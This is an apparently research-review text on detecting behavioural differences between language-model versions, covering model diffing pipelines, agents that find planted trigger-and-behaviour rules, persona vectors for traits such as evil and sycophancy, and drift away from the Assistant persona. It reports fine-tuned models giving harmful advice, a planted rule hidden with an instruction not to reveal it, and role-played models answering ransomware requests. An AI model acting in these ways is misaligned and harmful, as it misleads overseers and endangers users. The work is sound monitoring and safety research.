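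The most widespread difference was length. The fine-tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens and the original's 495.8, about seven times as many. Only the language-model pipeline reported this difference. Length can make answers seem different in other ways, since a 68-token answer has little room for caveats, headings or alternative views. A reader who saw only the short answers might call the model blunt or careless when it had mainly learned to be brief.

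The sparse autoencoder's odd hypothesis about connecting words may have come from gaps in its dictionary. Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521 of the 65,536 latents in a dictionary made by the company Goodfire, and suggest that Goodfire had removed many harmful ones. Kempf and colleagues used a Goodfire dictionary for the same layer of the same reader. If it too lacked latents for dangerous content, the pipeline could have described the harm only through whatever accompanied it, such as overconfidence and grammar. This is a guess, but removing harmful concepts from a dictionary would make harmful behaviour harder to find.

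### Two versions of Gemini

Kempf and colleagues also compared the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model from Google, with a preview from September 2025. No one had planted differences between the two versions, and Google had not documented the ones they found. The preview used more tables, headings and mathematical notation, while the stable version wrote more continuous, narrative prose in a conversational tone.

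A text search confirmed the formatting changes. Markdown tables (typed with vertical bars and hyphens) rose from 0.7% of answers in the stable version to 13.9% in the preview, and equations in LaTeX, a typesetting notation, rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge's results for tables were close to this count. It found a difference in table use on 57 held-out prompts (11.4%) and chose the preview in 55 of them.

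Most other hypotheses were less reliable. Their accuracy averaged 63.4% for the language-model pipeline and 72.3% for the sparse autoencoder, whereas both methods averaged over 87% on models fine-tuned to behave differently. One typical hypothesis, that the preview uses clear formatting and headings in its answers, had a frequency of 87.4% but an accuracy of only 70%. Ordinary updates seem to change a model less than deliberate fine-tuning does, at least on everyday prompts.

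Of these descriptions, only "narrative" and "conversational" sound like descriptions of character. The narrative hypothesis was right in 84.6% of the cases where the judge found a difference, but the judge found one in only 15.6% of all cases. "Narrative" may also be another description of the change in formatting, since an answer without tables and headings reads more like continuous prose.

Kempf and colleagues also looked for the individual tokens where the two versions' predictions differed most, which requires each model's next-token probabilities as well as its text. They then had both versions continue from those points 20 times. In a reply to a request for an anniversary message, the preview always began the next part with a Markdown heading, while the stable version always began it with bold type. They again found mostly differences in formatting and small changes of wording.

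### Whether a difference carries over to other subjects

The 500 held-out prompts show whether a hypothesis works on new prompts from the same mixture, but not whether a difference found in conversations about politics also appears in conversations about science, as it should if it reflects a trait. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) includes a check for this in its method.

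Pope and colleagues sort prompts into contexts, which are groups on one subject, and have a language model write one hypothesis per context about how the two models' answers differ, based on about 20 pairs of answers. A second language model, which isn't told which model wrote each answer, uses the hypothesis to score unseen answers from 0 to 100 according to which of the two models they resemble. From these scores they compute an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair of answers, one from each model, is scored in the right order. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compute it within the hypothesis's own context and then across the others. Because they test many hypotheses, they apply a correction designed to keep false hypotheses to about 5% of those accepted.

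As a trial, they instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (the same preview version that Kempf and colleagues used) to adopt one of 36 personas and compared it with the uninstructed model. In every run, at least one hypothesis from an unrelated context described the persona correctly. This standard is generous, since each run had 35 chances to meet it. A more informative result is that 65% of the contexts produced a correct description.

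Pope and colleagues also tried the method on changes that have a practical purpose. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. They also compared another Llama model with a copy in which they had altered ten facts by editing the weights directly. The table below gives results for prompts built from statements about 135 behaviours and attitudes (36 of them for the personas). Its last column shows how much of each AUC's margin over 0.5 remains in other contexts.

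| Change to the model | AUC in the same context | AUC in other contexts | Margin over chance that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to adopt a persona | 0.94 | 0.88 | 86% |
| Training on another model's reasoning | 0.74 | 0.69 | 78% |
| Ten edited facts | 0.63 | 0.57 | 56% |

One would expect this order if a persona affects behaviour everywhere and an edited fact mostly affects its own subject. The comparison is rough because the models and the number of contexts differ. The prompts are also similar in form, since each gives the model a statement about attitudes or conduct to respond to, and topics such as "agreeableness" and "interest in science" are closer to each other than insecure code is to marriage advice.

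The model with ten edited facts gave strange answers on other topics. One edit concerned Tirana, the capital of Albania, and the model began to mention Albania, Belarus and the Soviet Union in unrelated answers and to present entertainers as political figures. It also became more willing to justify harm or deception. Its answers to yes-or-no questions about the same attitudes hardly changed, so a questionnaire would have missed these changes.

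The method also compared Llama 2 with a version that researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. It found no differences on the 135 behaviours, but about ten on prompts that asked the model to complete factual statements, where the altered model was vaguer and less accurate. Finding no differences on the behaviours is reassuring, because a model asked to describe a difference will usually describe one even if none exists.

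### Agents that write their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour, as the 17 cases of harmful advice suggest. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an informal report from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes a language model agent that chooses its own questions. The agent first sends both models a seed prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a rainy Monday. It can ask each model for up to five answers to a prompt at a time, which shows how much each model's answers vary.

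The agent looks for a pattern, states it as a hypothesis and writes different prompts to try to disprove it. It has at most ten turns. It is instructed to assume the models are identical until the evidence rules that out at the 5% level, and to report no difference if the hypothesis fails. It sees only the models' answers, not their reasoning, and the models keep no memory of earlier prompts. The team ran the agent from 50 seed prompts for each comparison.

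The 5% rule allows a 5% chance of a false alarm for each pattern, so an agent that examined ten unrelated patterns would have a 40% chance of at least one. The team therefore gave the agent two copies of the same model, so any difference it reported had to be false. Google DeepMind describes the rate of such reports as low and expects that a separate agent for checking hypotheses would reduce it further. Pope and colleagues already separate proposing hypotheses from checking them.

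The team tested whether the agent finds real differences by planting rules in one of two otherwise identical models. Each rule paired a trigger with a behaviour. The seven triggers included a prompt under 30 words, a mention of an animal and a spelling mistake. The three behaviours were answering in French, avoiding the letter "e" and using British spelling. A separate model checked each prompt and added the hidden instruction only when the trigger was present, because an instruction can change a model's answers even when its trigger is absent. The altered model was also told not to reveal its instructions.

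A finding earned half a point for the right trigger and half a point for the right behaviour, and a narrower version of either earned a quarter. In one run, the rule was to answer in French when the prompt had fewer than 30 words. The agent received full marks for reporting that the model switched to French for English prompts shorter than about 175 characters, or roughly 30 words.

The agent often solved the problem fully or in part, and it was much better at identifying the behaviour than the trigger. Someone who doesn't know what triggers a behaviour can't tell whether it is a general trait or a response to one kind of prompt.

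None of the 50 seeds contained a spelling mistake, so the agent had to make one itself to discover that mistakes were the trigger. In one run with this trigger, it instead reported that the two models answered "Are you Gemini?" differently. That question is spelled correctly, so the rule should have been inactive, and the difference was due to either chance or a side effect of the set-up.

The team also tested whether access to the original model helps. They planted subtler behaviours, such as answers about 10% longer than usual or the opposite of the model's normal indentation in Python code. For comparison, they gave a nearly identical agent access to the altered model alone. The agent with both models scored higher in almost every combination of trigger and behaviour. This makes sense, since two-space indentation only looks unusual if one knows that the original model uses four.

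In one of these trials, the agent with a single model missed the indentation but noticed that the model named every fictional dog and cat Barnaby. An agent comparing two models that shared this habit would have no reason to report it. Similarly, comparing two equally sycophantic releases would not reveal their sycophancy.

### Habits, policies and candidate traits

Google DeepMind ran its agents on three pairs of Gemini models and obtained nearly 50 findings. Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose the three most interesting for each pair, and the team checked some of the findings by hand.

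| Models compared | Finding | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro | 2.5 Pro often adds suicide-helpline details when it refuses requests about weapons or violence. 3 Pro does so only if the user mentions self-harm. | Policy |
| | Asked to sound enthusiastic in a speech or diary entry, 3 Pro often adds emojis. 2.5 Pro uses capitals and exclamation marks. | Formatting habit |
| | The two choose different methods for computing Fibonacci numbers quickly. | Coding habit |
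| 2.0 Flash-Lite and 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.0 refuses unsafe requests with a stock sentence. 2.5 sometimes complies and otherwise offers safer alternatives. | Policy |
| | 2.0 ends every answer with a line break, even when told not to. | Formatting habit |
| | 2.0 often adds a heading about "key improvements" to code that it has just written from scratch. | Wording habit |
| 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash | 3 Flash gives stories about a "brave" doctor or sailor a male hero, often named Elias Thorne. | Wording habit |
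| | 3 Flash meets exact word counts that 2.5 Flash often misses. | Skill |
| | 2.5 Flash misreads line breaks in pasted Python code and misses an error. | Skill |

Five of the nine findings are habits, two concern policy and two are differences in skill. The policy findings could reflect caution or concern for the user, but each involves only one kind of request, and a changed rule about helplines or refusals would explain it. The emoji finding is the closest to a trait, but both models expressed enthusiasm when asked to and differed only in how they typed it.

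The agent's instructions may partly explain why it reports so few traits. It must state exactly when a difference occurs and avoid hypotheses so broad that they always apply. These criteria favour findings such as a name that recurs in stories about brave professionals over a general tendency towards flattery or hostility. Before concluding that successive Gemini models have the same character, one would want to see what the agents report under the opposite instructions.

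Jiang and colleagues compared Grok-4 with nine other leading models on 1,000 chat prompts and found that it clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton that ended with a question about how many had left "the basket". Grok-4 pointed out that there was no basket earlier in the riddle and set out several readings. Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5-turbo to GPT-5, and found that each new generation discussed trade-offs more often. Starting with GPT-4.1, the models also offered personalised follow-ups.

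The 20-point gap between Grok-4 and its rivals in attention to ambiguity is weak evidence of a trait such as carefulness, because one short sentence in a prompt can change a model's answers almost as much without any training. When Jiang and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Flash in a system prompt that it was being evaluated, "structured thinking" rose by 19 points in its answers to coding problems. The growing discussion of trade-offs is stronger evidence because it continued through several releases, though part of the increase may come from longer answers. An offer of further help at the end of an answer could be a learned closing formula.

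Llama-3-70b is the strongest candidate for a whole persona, since its friendliness, humour, use of "I" and "you" and reluctance to moralise would fit one character. Dunlap and colleagues confirmed on unseen pairs that their axes distinguish the models, so the result meets the first of the five tests. The result is weaker on the fourth test, which requires evidence from unrelated situations. After one round of VibeCheck, the axes identified the model in 74% of pairs about writing or general conversation but only 65% of those about science and coding. Dunlap and colleagues also didn't examine whether the same answers tended to be friendly, funny and unpreachy. Separate habits appearing in different answers could give the same 80%.

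The fine-tuned Qwen is the best example of a serious change in one trait. Its harmful advice passed the test on unseen prompts. WildChat's prompts cover far more than money, but the 3.4% frequency doesn't show how many of the 17 cases were outside finance. Kempf and colleagues had no control pair, such as the same Qwen fine-tuned on equally short but sound financial advice. That control would show which differences come from the bad advice and which from the style of the examples. They also can't run the third test, which changes an internal quantity and looks for a change in behaviour, because their methods use only text.

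One model was trained to assume that its users are female. Both pipelines and the agents also failed to find this assumption, although they found other real differences in the model. The assumption hardly ever showed in the model's answers to the WildChat prompts.

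## Tracking a named trait from checkpoint to checkpoint

Comparing answers can miss a tendency that rarely shows in them, such as one trained model's assumption that its users are female. Researchers with access to the models' activations can instead pick a trait, find a direction in them that represents it, and measure how far each variant's activations have shifted along it. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) set out the usual method in *Persona Vectors*, using traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination (inventing facts).

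### Building a persona vector

The method needs only a trait's name and a short description. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, followed it to find a vector for altruism in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

1. They put 50 moral dilemmas to the model, each with five prefixes that encourage altruism and five that encourage self-interest, which gave 500 answers.
2. GPT-4.1-mini, the LLM judge that Chen and colleagues also used, scored each answer from 0 to 100 for altruism. Sun and Zhang kept a pair only if the answer meant to be altruistic scored at least 50 and its counterpart scored below 50.
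3. For each remaining answer, they averaged the model's activations over all the tokens.
4. They subtracted the average for the selfish answers from the average for the altruistic ones.

The filter matters because a model may ignore its instructions, and a generous answer to a selfish prompt would then count on the wrong side. Write S⁺ for the answers that show the trait, S⁻ for those that don't, and a⁽ⁱ⁾ for the average activations of answer i. The persona vector is

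$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|S^+|}\sum_{i \in S^+} a_\ell^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|S^-|}\sum_{j \in S^-} a_\ell^{(j)}$$

where ℓ is a layer, one of the successive steps in which a model computes its activations. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 of them. The subtraction cancels what the two sets of answers share, such as the subject of the dilemmas. It leaves altruism, but also anything that tends to accompany altruism in the model's writing, such as a warmer tone.

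Steering then tests whether the vector affects behaviour. At every token, the researcher adds αv to the activations h, where α sets the strength. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reports that a model steered towards evil gives slightly less ethical advice at α = 0.5, suggests manipulation and deception at 1.5, and writes extreme content with apparent enthusiasm at 2.5. Chen and colleagues use the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

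Steering towards a trait generally works better than steering away from it, as both Chen and colleagues and Sun and Zhang found. In the Dictator Game, where one player divides $100 and the other has no say, Qwen gave away $15 on average without steering and up to $55 when steered towards altruism with α = 3. It gave slightly less when steered mildly away from altruism, but beyond α = −2 the amount rose again, so selfishness may not simply be the reverse of the altruism direction.

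Sun and Zhang also built a vector for forgiveness. The judge's ratings of forgiveness rose in every game, but in several games the model's choices became less forgiving. In one, it wrote about "rebuilding confidence" with a player who had betrayed it, but sent that player smaller sums. Most studies of persona vectors measure success by a judge's rating of the text, so some of their effects could also be changes in wording without matching changes in behaviour.

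### Measuring a shift between two variants

Once the vector exists, measuring a change takes one more subtraction. Average the activations of each variant over the same prompts, subtract the earlier average from the later one, and project the result onto the persona vector:

$$s = (\bar{a}_{\text{after}} - \bar{a}_{\text{before}}) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Suppose the activations are only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) over sycophantic answers and (1, 1) over frank ones. The persona vector is the difference, (3, 4), which has length 5. If the model's average on ordinary prompts is (2, 1) before fine-tuning and (5, 2) after it, the change is (3, 1) and its projection is (3 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5, or 2.6. The model has moved toward sycophancy by about half the distance between the frank and sycophantic averages. The projection measures only the part of a change that lies along the persona vector.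 If training had moved the average to (6, −2) instead, the change would have been (4, −3), which is larger, but its projection would be (4 × 3 − 3 × 4)/5 = 0.

The measured shift also depends on which tokens the researcher uses. If each variant's activations come from its own answers, part of the shift comes from differences in the text. In the example, the original model's reading is 2.0 and the fine-tuned model's is 4.6. If the fine-tuned model's reading were 2.6 on the original model's answers, only 0.6 of the shift would come from the changed weights. The other 2.0 would come from the new wording, which anyone could have noticed by comparing the answers.

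Measuring at the last token of the prompt avoids this, because both variants have then processed identical text. Lambert reports that the projection at this token predicts how strongly the model will express the trait in its answer. A developer could therefore use the projection as a warning before the answer appears.

A projection that predicts one model's answers to different prompts may not capture what training did. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment in which other researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code. The model moved along a direction for a misaligned persona when they trained a low-rank adapter, which restricts how the weights can change, but not when they used the same data to update all the weights (full fine-tuning). The match between the shift and the direction weakened as they enlarged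 the adapter, and its sign reversed under full fine-tuning. A control pair should therefore use the same training method as well as similar data.

### Screening data and preventing a shift

The same vector can flag training examples before anyone trains on them. For a prompt x with a proposed training answer y, let y′ be the answer that the original model would give by itself. The projection difference is

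$$d(x, y) = \big(a(x, y) - a(x, y')\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Subtracting the reading for the model's own answer corrects for the subject of the question. For example, on a vector for evil, an answer about a murder mystery might have a reading of 3.5 and the model's own answer to the same question a reading of 3.0, a difference of only 0.5. An answer about tax with a reading of 2.8 is more suspicious if the model's own answer has a reading of 0.4, because the difference is 2.4. Lambert writes that this method catches examples that ordinary content filters miss. One likely reason is that filters check a single answer for harmful content, and an answer may be more flattering than the model's own without containing anything harmful.

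Chen and colleagues also try to prevent a trait from increasing by adding its persona vector to the activations during fine-tuning and removing it afterwards, which they call preventative steering. Suppose the training data reward a sycophancy reading of 5 and the model starts at 2. Ordinary training changes the weights to raise the reading by 3. If the vector supplies those 3 units during training, the weights don't have to change in that direction, and the reading returns to 2 when the vector is removed.

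Steering the other way during training, away from the persona direction, should then increase misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that doing this while training a model on bad medical advice raised broad misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, whereas a random vector of the same size lowered it. The experiment used one 7-billion-parameter model and one seed per condition, so it only modestly supports the explanation. Preventative steering may also have side effects. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) notes that Chen and colleagues favoured the method for preserving a model's capabilities but did not test how it affects refusals of harmful requests.

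### Four traits through the pretraining of OLMo-3

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) studies when persona vectors first form in OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. The study uses 17 pretraining checkpoints, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, and four traits: evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous.

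Base models have not learned to follow a system prompt, so the team turned each prompt into a story fragment. Each fragment described a character called Alex as either malicious or kind, then ended with an opening such as "If Alex found his neighbor's lost wallet with a lot of cash inside", which the model continued. The judge scored each continuation for the trait and for coherence, and the team used only those scoring above 50 on both to compute the vector.

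The size of a model's activations changes greatly during pretraining, so a fixed amount of steering would be strong at one checkpoint and weak at another. The team therefore scaled the vector to the typical size of the activations in the model they were steering:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell + c\,\mu_\ell\,\frac{v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert}$$

Here μ is the average length of the activation vector at that layer. With c = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as a typical activation vector. They then measured how much steering raised the judge's trait score on 20 neutral prompts, with ten continuations of each.

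The model's text was incoherent at 4.2 billion tokens, and there was still no usable vector at 8.4 billion. At about 13 billion, within the first 0.22% of pretraining, vectors for evil, sycophancy and impoliteness all had a significant effect. The table shows the rise in trait score when the team steered each checkpoint with its own vector.

| Checkpoint | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
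|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable vector | 9.7 | 12.1 | 16.9 | 1.2 |
| End of pretraining | 16.5 | 16.2 | 38.1 | 5.3 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 32.3 | 41.5 | 2.5 | 23.3 |
| After preference training | 17.2 | 26.1 | 17.8 | 11.0 |
| Finished chat model | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

The first humorous vector appeared at 21 billion tokens, and its effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that humour takes more linguistic skill than malice, which is common online and easy to imitate. Earlier checkpoints may also contain some form of these directions, but the method can't find them until the model writes coherent text.

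The early effects are specific to the trait vectors. The team repeated the steering with random vectors and with vectors built from the same answers with shuffled labels. Both kinds left the trait scores near zero or lowered them, while the trait vectors had effects three to ten times as large.

Individual figures are less reliable. The effect of the sycophantic vector was 7 points at 210 billion tokens, 42 at 415 billion and 14 at 3 trillion, which looks more like noise from a small set of prompts than a real change during training. The judge's scores for early checkpoints are also somewhat doubtful. One steered continuation scored 79 for sycophancy although it mostly describes Alex's clients smiling at him and loving him, which is almost the reverse of Alex flattering them. Human raters agreed with the judge 91% of the time, but they compared only pairs in which it had scored one text below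 20 and the other above 70, so the test covered only clear cases.

### Old vectors in a finished chat model

Moskvoretskii and colleagues steered the finished chat model with trait vectors from every usable pretraining checkpoint, and concluded that the early ones still work. If post-training had built its own representation of each trait, vectors from the base model would have had little effect.

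| Source of the vector | Evil | Sycophantic | Impolite | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable checkpoint | 0.09 | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| End of pretraining | 11.3 | 7.1 | 9.6 | 1.2 |
| The chat model itself | 19.4 | 20.1 | 20.6 | 8.6 |

The effects are again increases on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two rows are only roughly comparable for impoliteness, because the layer and steering strength differed.

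The conclusion is well founded for the end of pretraining, since all four vectors had a significant effect. It is much weaker for the start. The earliest evil vector raised the score by less than a tenth of a point, which is statistically significant but practically unimportant. Impolite vectors had no significant effect until about 3 trillion tokens, roughly halfway through pretraining. Only sycophancy transferred early to any useful extent.

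The geometry helps to explain this. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree, from 1 for identical directions to 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity between the earliest vectors and those from the end of pretraining was about 0.3, an angle of about 73 degrees. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would almost always have a similarity near zero, so 0.3 is a real but partial resemblance. The directions changed most early in pretraining and then settled, and the sycophantic vector stayed closest to its original direction.

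Apertus-8B, another open model, gave broadly similar results. Its earliest public checkpoint comes at 210 billion tokens, or 1.4% of its pretraining, which is too late to confirm the 0.22% figure. Vectors for evil and impoliteness already had a significant effect on that checkpoint. On the finished chat model, sycophancy and impoliteness vectors worked consistently only if they came from checkpoints at about 3 trillion tokens or later, and these raised scores sometimes by 30 points or more. Evil vectors from all stages had little effect on the chat model, and even the one from the end of pretraining added only 4.5 points.

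### The effect of preference training

OLMo-3's post-training has three stages: supervised fine-tuning, preference training, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that personas are suppressed mainly during preference training. The effect of steering each checkpoint with its own vector fell at that stage by 15 points each for evil and sycophancy and by 12 for humour. The final stage made little further difference.

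The transferred vectors support this for evil and impoliteness. All 15 evil vectors and all 15 impoliteness vectors from pretraining had a smaller effect after preference training than before it. But 13 of the 15 sycophancy vectors had a slightly larger effect after preference training. The fall in the first table may therefore reflect the unusual strength of the vector taken from the fine-tuned checkpoint more than the model's resistance to sycophancy. The Apertus results can't show which explanation is right, because the team tested only the finished chat model and none of the intermediate stages.

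Preference training plausibly makes a model harder to push towards malice, since people comparing two answers seldom prefer the malicious one. But they often prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their choices is less likely to suppress flattery.

### A direction that works and a trait the model has

Moskvoretskii and colleagues say that pretraining sets the persona and post-training "only tunes its volume". This is close to the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character that the base model can already simulate. But showing that an old vector can still steer the model doesn't show that either model has the trait without steering.

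The vectors in the study came from text about a malicious character named Alex, so they capture how the model writes such a character. A model can write malicious characters without tending to behave maliciously itself. Without steering, the final base model's evil score averaged under 2 out of 100 on the study's prompts.

Default behaviour can change greatly while such directions persist. Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, gave OLMo-3-7B checkpoints 1,652 situations in which someone needed advice. An LLM judge sorted the replies into five types, one of which comforts people while supporting their own judgement. This type made up 26.9% of the base model's replies, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning, 78.2% after preference training, and 74.0% in the finished model. Two other judges also found an increase.

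Comforting someone isn't the same as being sycophantic, so these figures don't directly contradict the steering results, but they do make the word "only" hard to defend. The base model reassured one person in four and the chat model reassured three in four, so the chat model behaves differently by default, even if its activations contain the same directions. Most of that change came with supervised fine-tuning. A study of one trait's steering effects can't identify the training stage that matters for character in general.

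Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, separate the two questions by giving each of 53 traits a baseline score, measured without steering, and a gain, the average rise in score under the strongest steering. They call a trait "natural" if its baseline is at least 70 and its gain at most 10, and "steerable" if its baseline is below 70 and its gain at least 10. A trait is "intractable" if both are low or if they can't obtain a usable vector.

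In both models tested, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, all nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, including "resourceful" and "goal-oriented", were natural. Steering had its largest effects on exaggeration, hallucination and sycophancy, which were not natural. A psychologist who hadn't seen the results marked ten of 17 therapy-related traits as undesirable. None of the ten was natural in either model, and at least nine were steerable in each. A large steering effect therefore suggests, if anything, that the model lacks the trait by default, partly because a trait that already scores 95 can't gain more than 5 points.

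A failed extraction doesn't prove that a trait's direction is absent. gpt-oss-20b refused to write examples when the system prompt contained the word "evil", so there was nothing to average into a vector. But a vector from a fine-tuned copy of the model still steered the original towards evil. If one checkpoint yields a vector and the next one doesn't, the later model may only have learned to refuse to write the examples.

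### Which side of a trait the prompts bring out

The vector extracted for a trait depends strongly on the prompts used. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted three evil vectors from OLMo-3, one from descriptions of Alex, one from short dialogues in which he speaks, and one from stories. Each vector raised evil scores on its own kind of text and, with one marginal exception, on the other two. Yet the cosine similarity between any two of them was below 0.5, so changing the format within a single checkpoint turned the vector by more than 60 degrees, not far short of the 73 degrees between the vectors from the start and end of pretraining.

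The vectors also produced different kinds of evil. The team sorted the steered answers using a psychologist's four categories: harm as a means to an end, harm in the name of a moral ideal, retaliation for a wounded ego, and sadism. Harm as a means to an end was the most common throughout. The vector from descriptions produced more retaliation, while the one from dialogues produced more harm in the name of an ideal and very little sadism. But in Apertus, the dialogue vector produced more sadism.

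Even with the format fixed, the mixture of dispositions in the evil answers changed over time. Sadism became more common early in OLMo-3's pretraining, and the same happened in Apertus. Vectors called "evil" from two checkpoints can therefore represent somewhat different dispositions.

The choice of model to write the prompts or score the answers seems to matter less than the situation in which a model expresses the trait. When the team replaced GPT-4.1-mini with a DeepSeek model as the judge, each trait's vector stayed almost the same, with a similarity of at least 0.93. *PERSONA* (2026), which builds vectors for the Big Five personality traits, found that the vectors still worked well on Llama-3-8B when smaller open models wrote the contrasting prompts. A claim that a trait persisted between two checkpoints would be stronger if it held for several formats.

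### Traits that nobody named

A persona vector can only track a trait that someone has named, because the prompts, the judge's instructions and the direction are all derived from the name. Researchers can still cover many traits. *The Assistant Axis* (2026), a study of the default persona, used Chen and colleagues' prompt-writing procedure on 240 traits. Zeng and colleagues estimate that a full search over layers and steering strengths takes about ten hours of GPU time per trait, so covering a few hundred traits is feasible for a small model.

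The more traits a researcher tracks, the more likely it is that some of their directions overlap. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found that the evil and impolite vectors moved in parallel during pretraining, and suggested that the two may be intertwined. If their cosine similarity were 0.6, a model that moved 5 units along the impolite vector would also shift 3 units along the evil vector. Someone tracking only evil would mistake the added rudeness for malice.

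Tracking named traits can also miss a real change. The model that learned archaic bird names and then answered as though it lived in the nineteenth century might show no shift along the vectors for evil, sycophancy or hallucination. A vector for "old-fashioned" would probably register the change, but few people would think to build one before reading the answers. Similarly, for the model trained to assume that its users are female, contrasting prompts would be easy to write, but only for someone who already suspected that assumption.

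## How far the Assistant persona holds within a conversation

Giving each checkpoint a single score for a trait assumes that a model's character stays about the same across conversations. In *The Assistant Axis*, Christina Lu and colleagues tested this assumption for the Assistant persona as a whole in three open chat models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

### From 275 roles to one axis

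To see how the Assistant differs from other personas, the team had each model play 275 roles, such as editor, gamer, oracle and hive. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. One question, for example, asked how it views people who take credit for others' work. For the default Assistant, the team collected answers to the same questions with neutral instructions ("Respond as yourself") or no instructions.

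An LLM judge then classified each answer as full role-play if the model never mentioned being an AI, or partial role-play if it called itself an AI but took on some of the role. The team discarded answers that were neither and averaged the activations separately for full and partial role-play. This gave between 377 and 463 role vectors per model.

Principal component analysis finds the direction along which such vectors differ most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. Between 4 and 19 of these directions, called components, accounted for 70% of the variation among the roles, which is few for a space with thousands of dimensions. But on ordinary chatbot answers, the components explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. Most of the rest probably comes from the subject and wording of the answers.

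The first component was much the same in all three models, with characters such as the bard, the ghost and the trickster at one end and the evaluator, the reviewer and the consultant at the other. On a scale where the two most extreme roles on each component are at 0 and 1, the default Assistant was 0.03 from the consultant's end of the first component and at least 0.27 from either end of each of the next nine.

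Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant axis more directly, using the same kind of subtraction that gives a persona vector. They took the average activation for the default Assistant and subtracted the average of the vectors for full role-play. Activations high on the axis resemble the Assistant's. In the three main models, the axis is similar to the first component, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. The axis is still the safer choice for new models, because in Llama 3.1 70B the Assistant was not at either end of the first component.

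The far end of the axis is an average of hundreds of unrelated characters, so it doesn't represent any one persona. Steering away from the Assistant had different effects in different models. When told to be an economist and asked where it came from, Qwen normally answered that Alibaba had developed it, but after some steering it answered that it had been born in São Paulo. Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman identities, and under strong steering both Gemma and Llama produced mystical, theatrical prose.

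### The axis in base models

Two experiments suggest that part of the axis predates post-training. In the first, the team ran role-play answers from Gemma's chat model through the base model and repeated the analysis. The two models' first components had a cosine similarity of 0.93, and their vectors for any given role had a similarity above 0.99. But because both models processed the same text, this shows only that they represent written characters similarly, not which character the base model would adopt by itself.

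In the second, more informative experiment, the team steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B using the axis from their chat models and had them complete openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more completions about helpers and professionals, such as therapists and consultants, and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose. The axis therefore seems to have started as a distinction between kinds of people and become associated with AI later.

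### Which conversations move a model

In 2024, Li and colleagues found that LLaMA-2-70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking to itself, according to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026). Lu and colleagues looked for the same persona drift in models with no assigned personality. They covered four subjects: coding, writing, therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Each model had 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each subject, with another AI system playing the user. The team repeated the experiment with Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as the user. They then projected the average activations of each answer onto the axis.

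Coding conversations stayed in the Assistant's usual range throughout. Therapy and philosophy conversations ended much lower on the axis in all three models and with all three simulated users. Writing conversations were stable in Qwen and Llama but drifted somewhat in Gemma, probably because users asked for particular literary voices.

Much of the movement looks like a reaction to the latest message rather than a gradual drift. The team converted 15,000 user messages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and used these to predict the position of the model's next answer. The message alone explained between 53% and 77% of the variation in position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer.

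A model can also move back toward the Assistant persona. In one conversation, a prompt made Qwen play a broker of insider information, and its position fell below the Assistant's range. When the user began asking for ordinary explanations, the position rose back into that range. Qwen then refused to help obtain a fake passport in half of the repeated trials, although it had consistently answered earlier unethical requests.

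A model can have a low position while keeping its persona. When a user asks for rougher, more ironic prose, the model writes in a style unlike the Assistant's usual one, and its position falls even though it is being helpful.

### Position on the axis and harmful answers

To test whether distance from the Assistant matters for safety, the team put Qwen into one of the 275 roles, asked a harmless question, and then made a harmful request, such as asking for ransomware tactics. They tried 2,750 combinations of role and first question, and followed each with 440 different harmful requests. The position of the first answer correlated moderately with the rate of harmful second answers (0.39 to 0.52), so it accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate.

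Answers near the Assistant's end very rarely preceded harmful ones. Farther away, how often the model gave harmful answers depended on the role. The demon gave more of them than the angel, although the two were about equally far from the Assistant. A position near the Assistant's end is therefore fairly good evidence that the model will behave safely, but a position far from it is little evidence of which character has replaced the Assistant.

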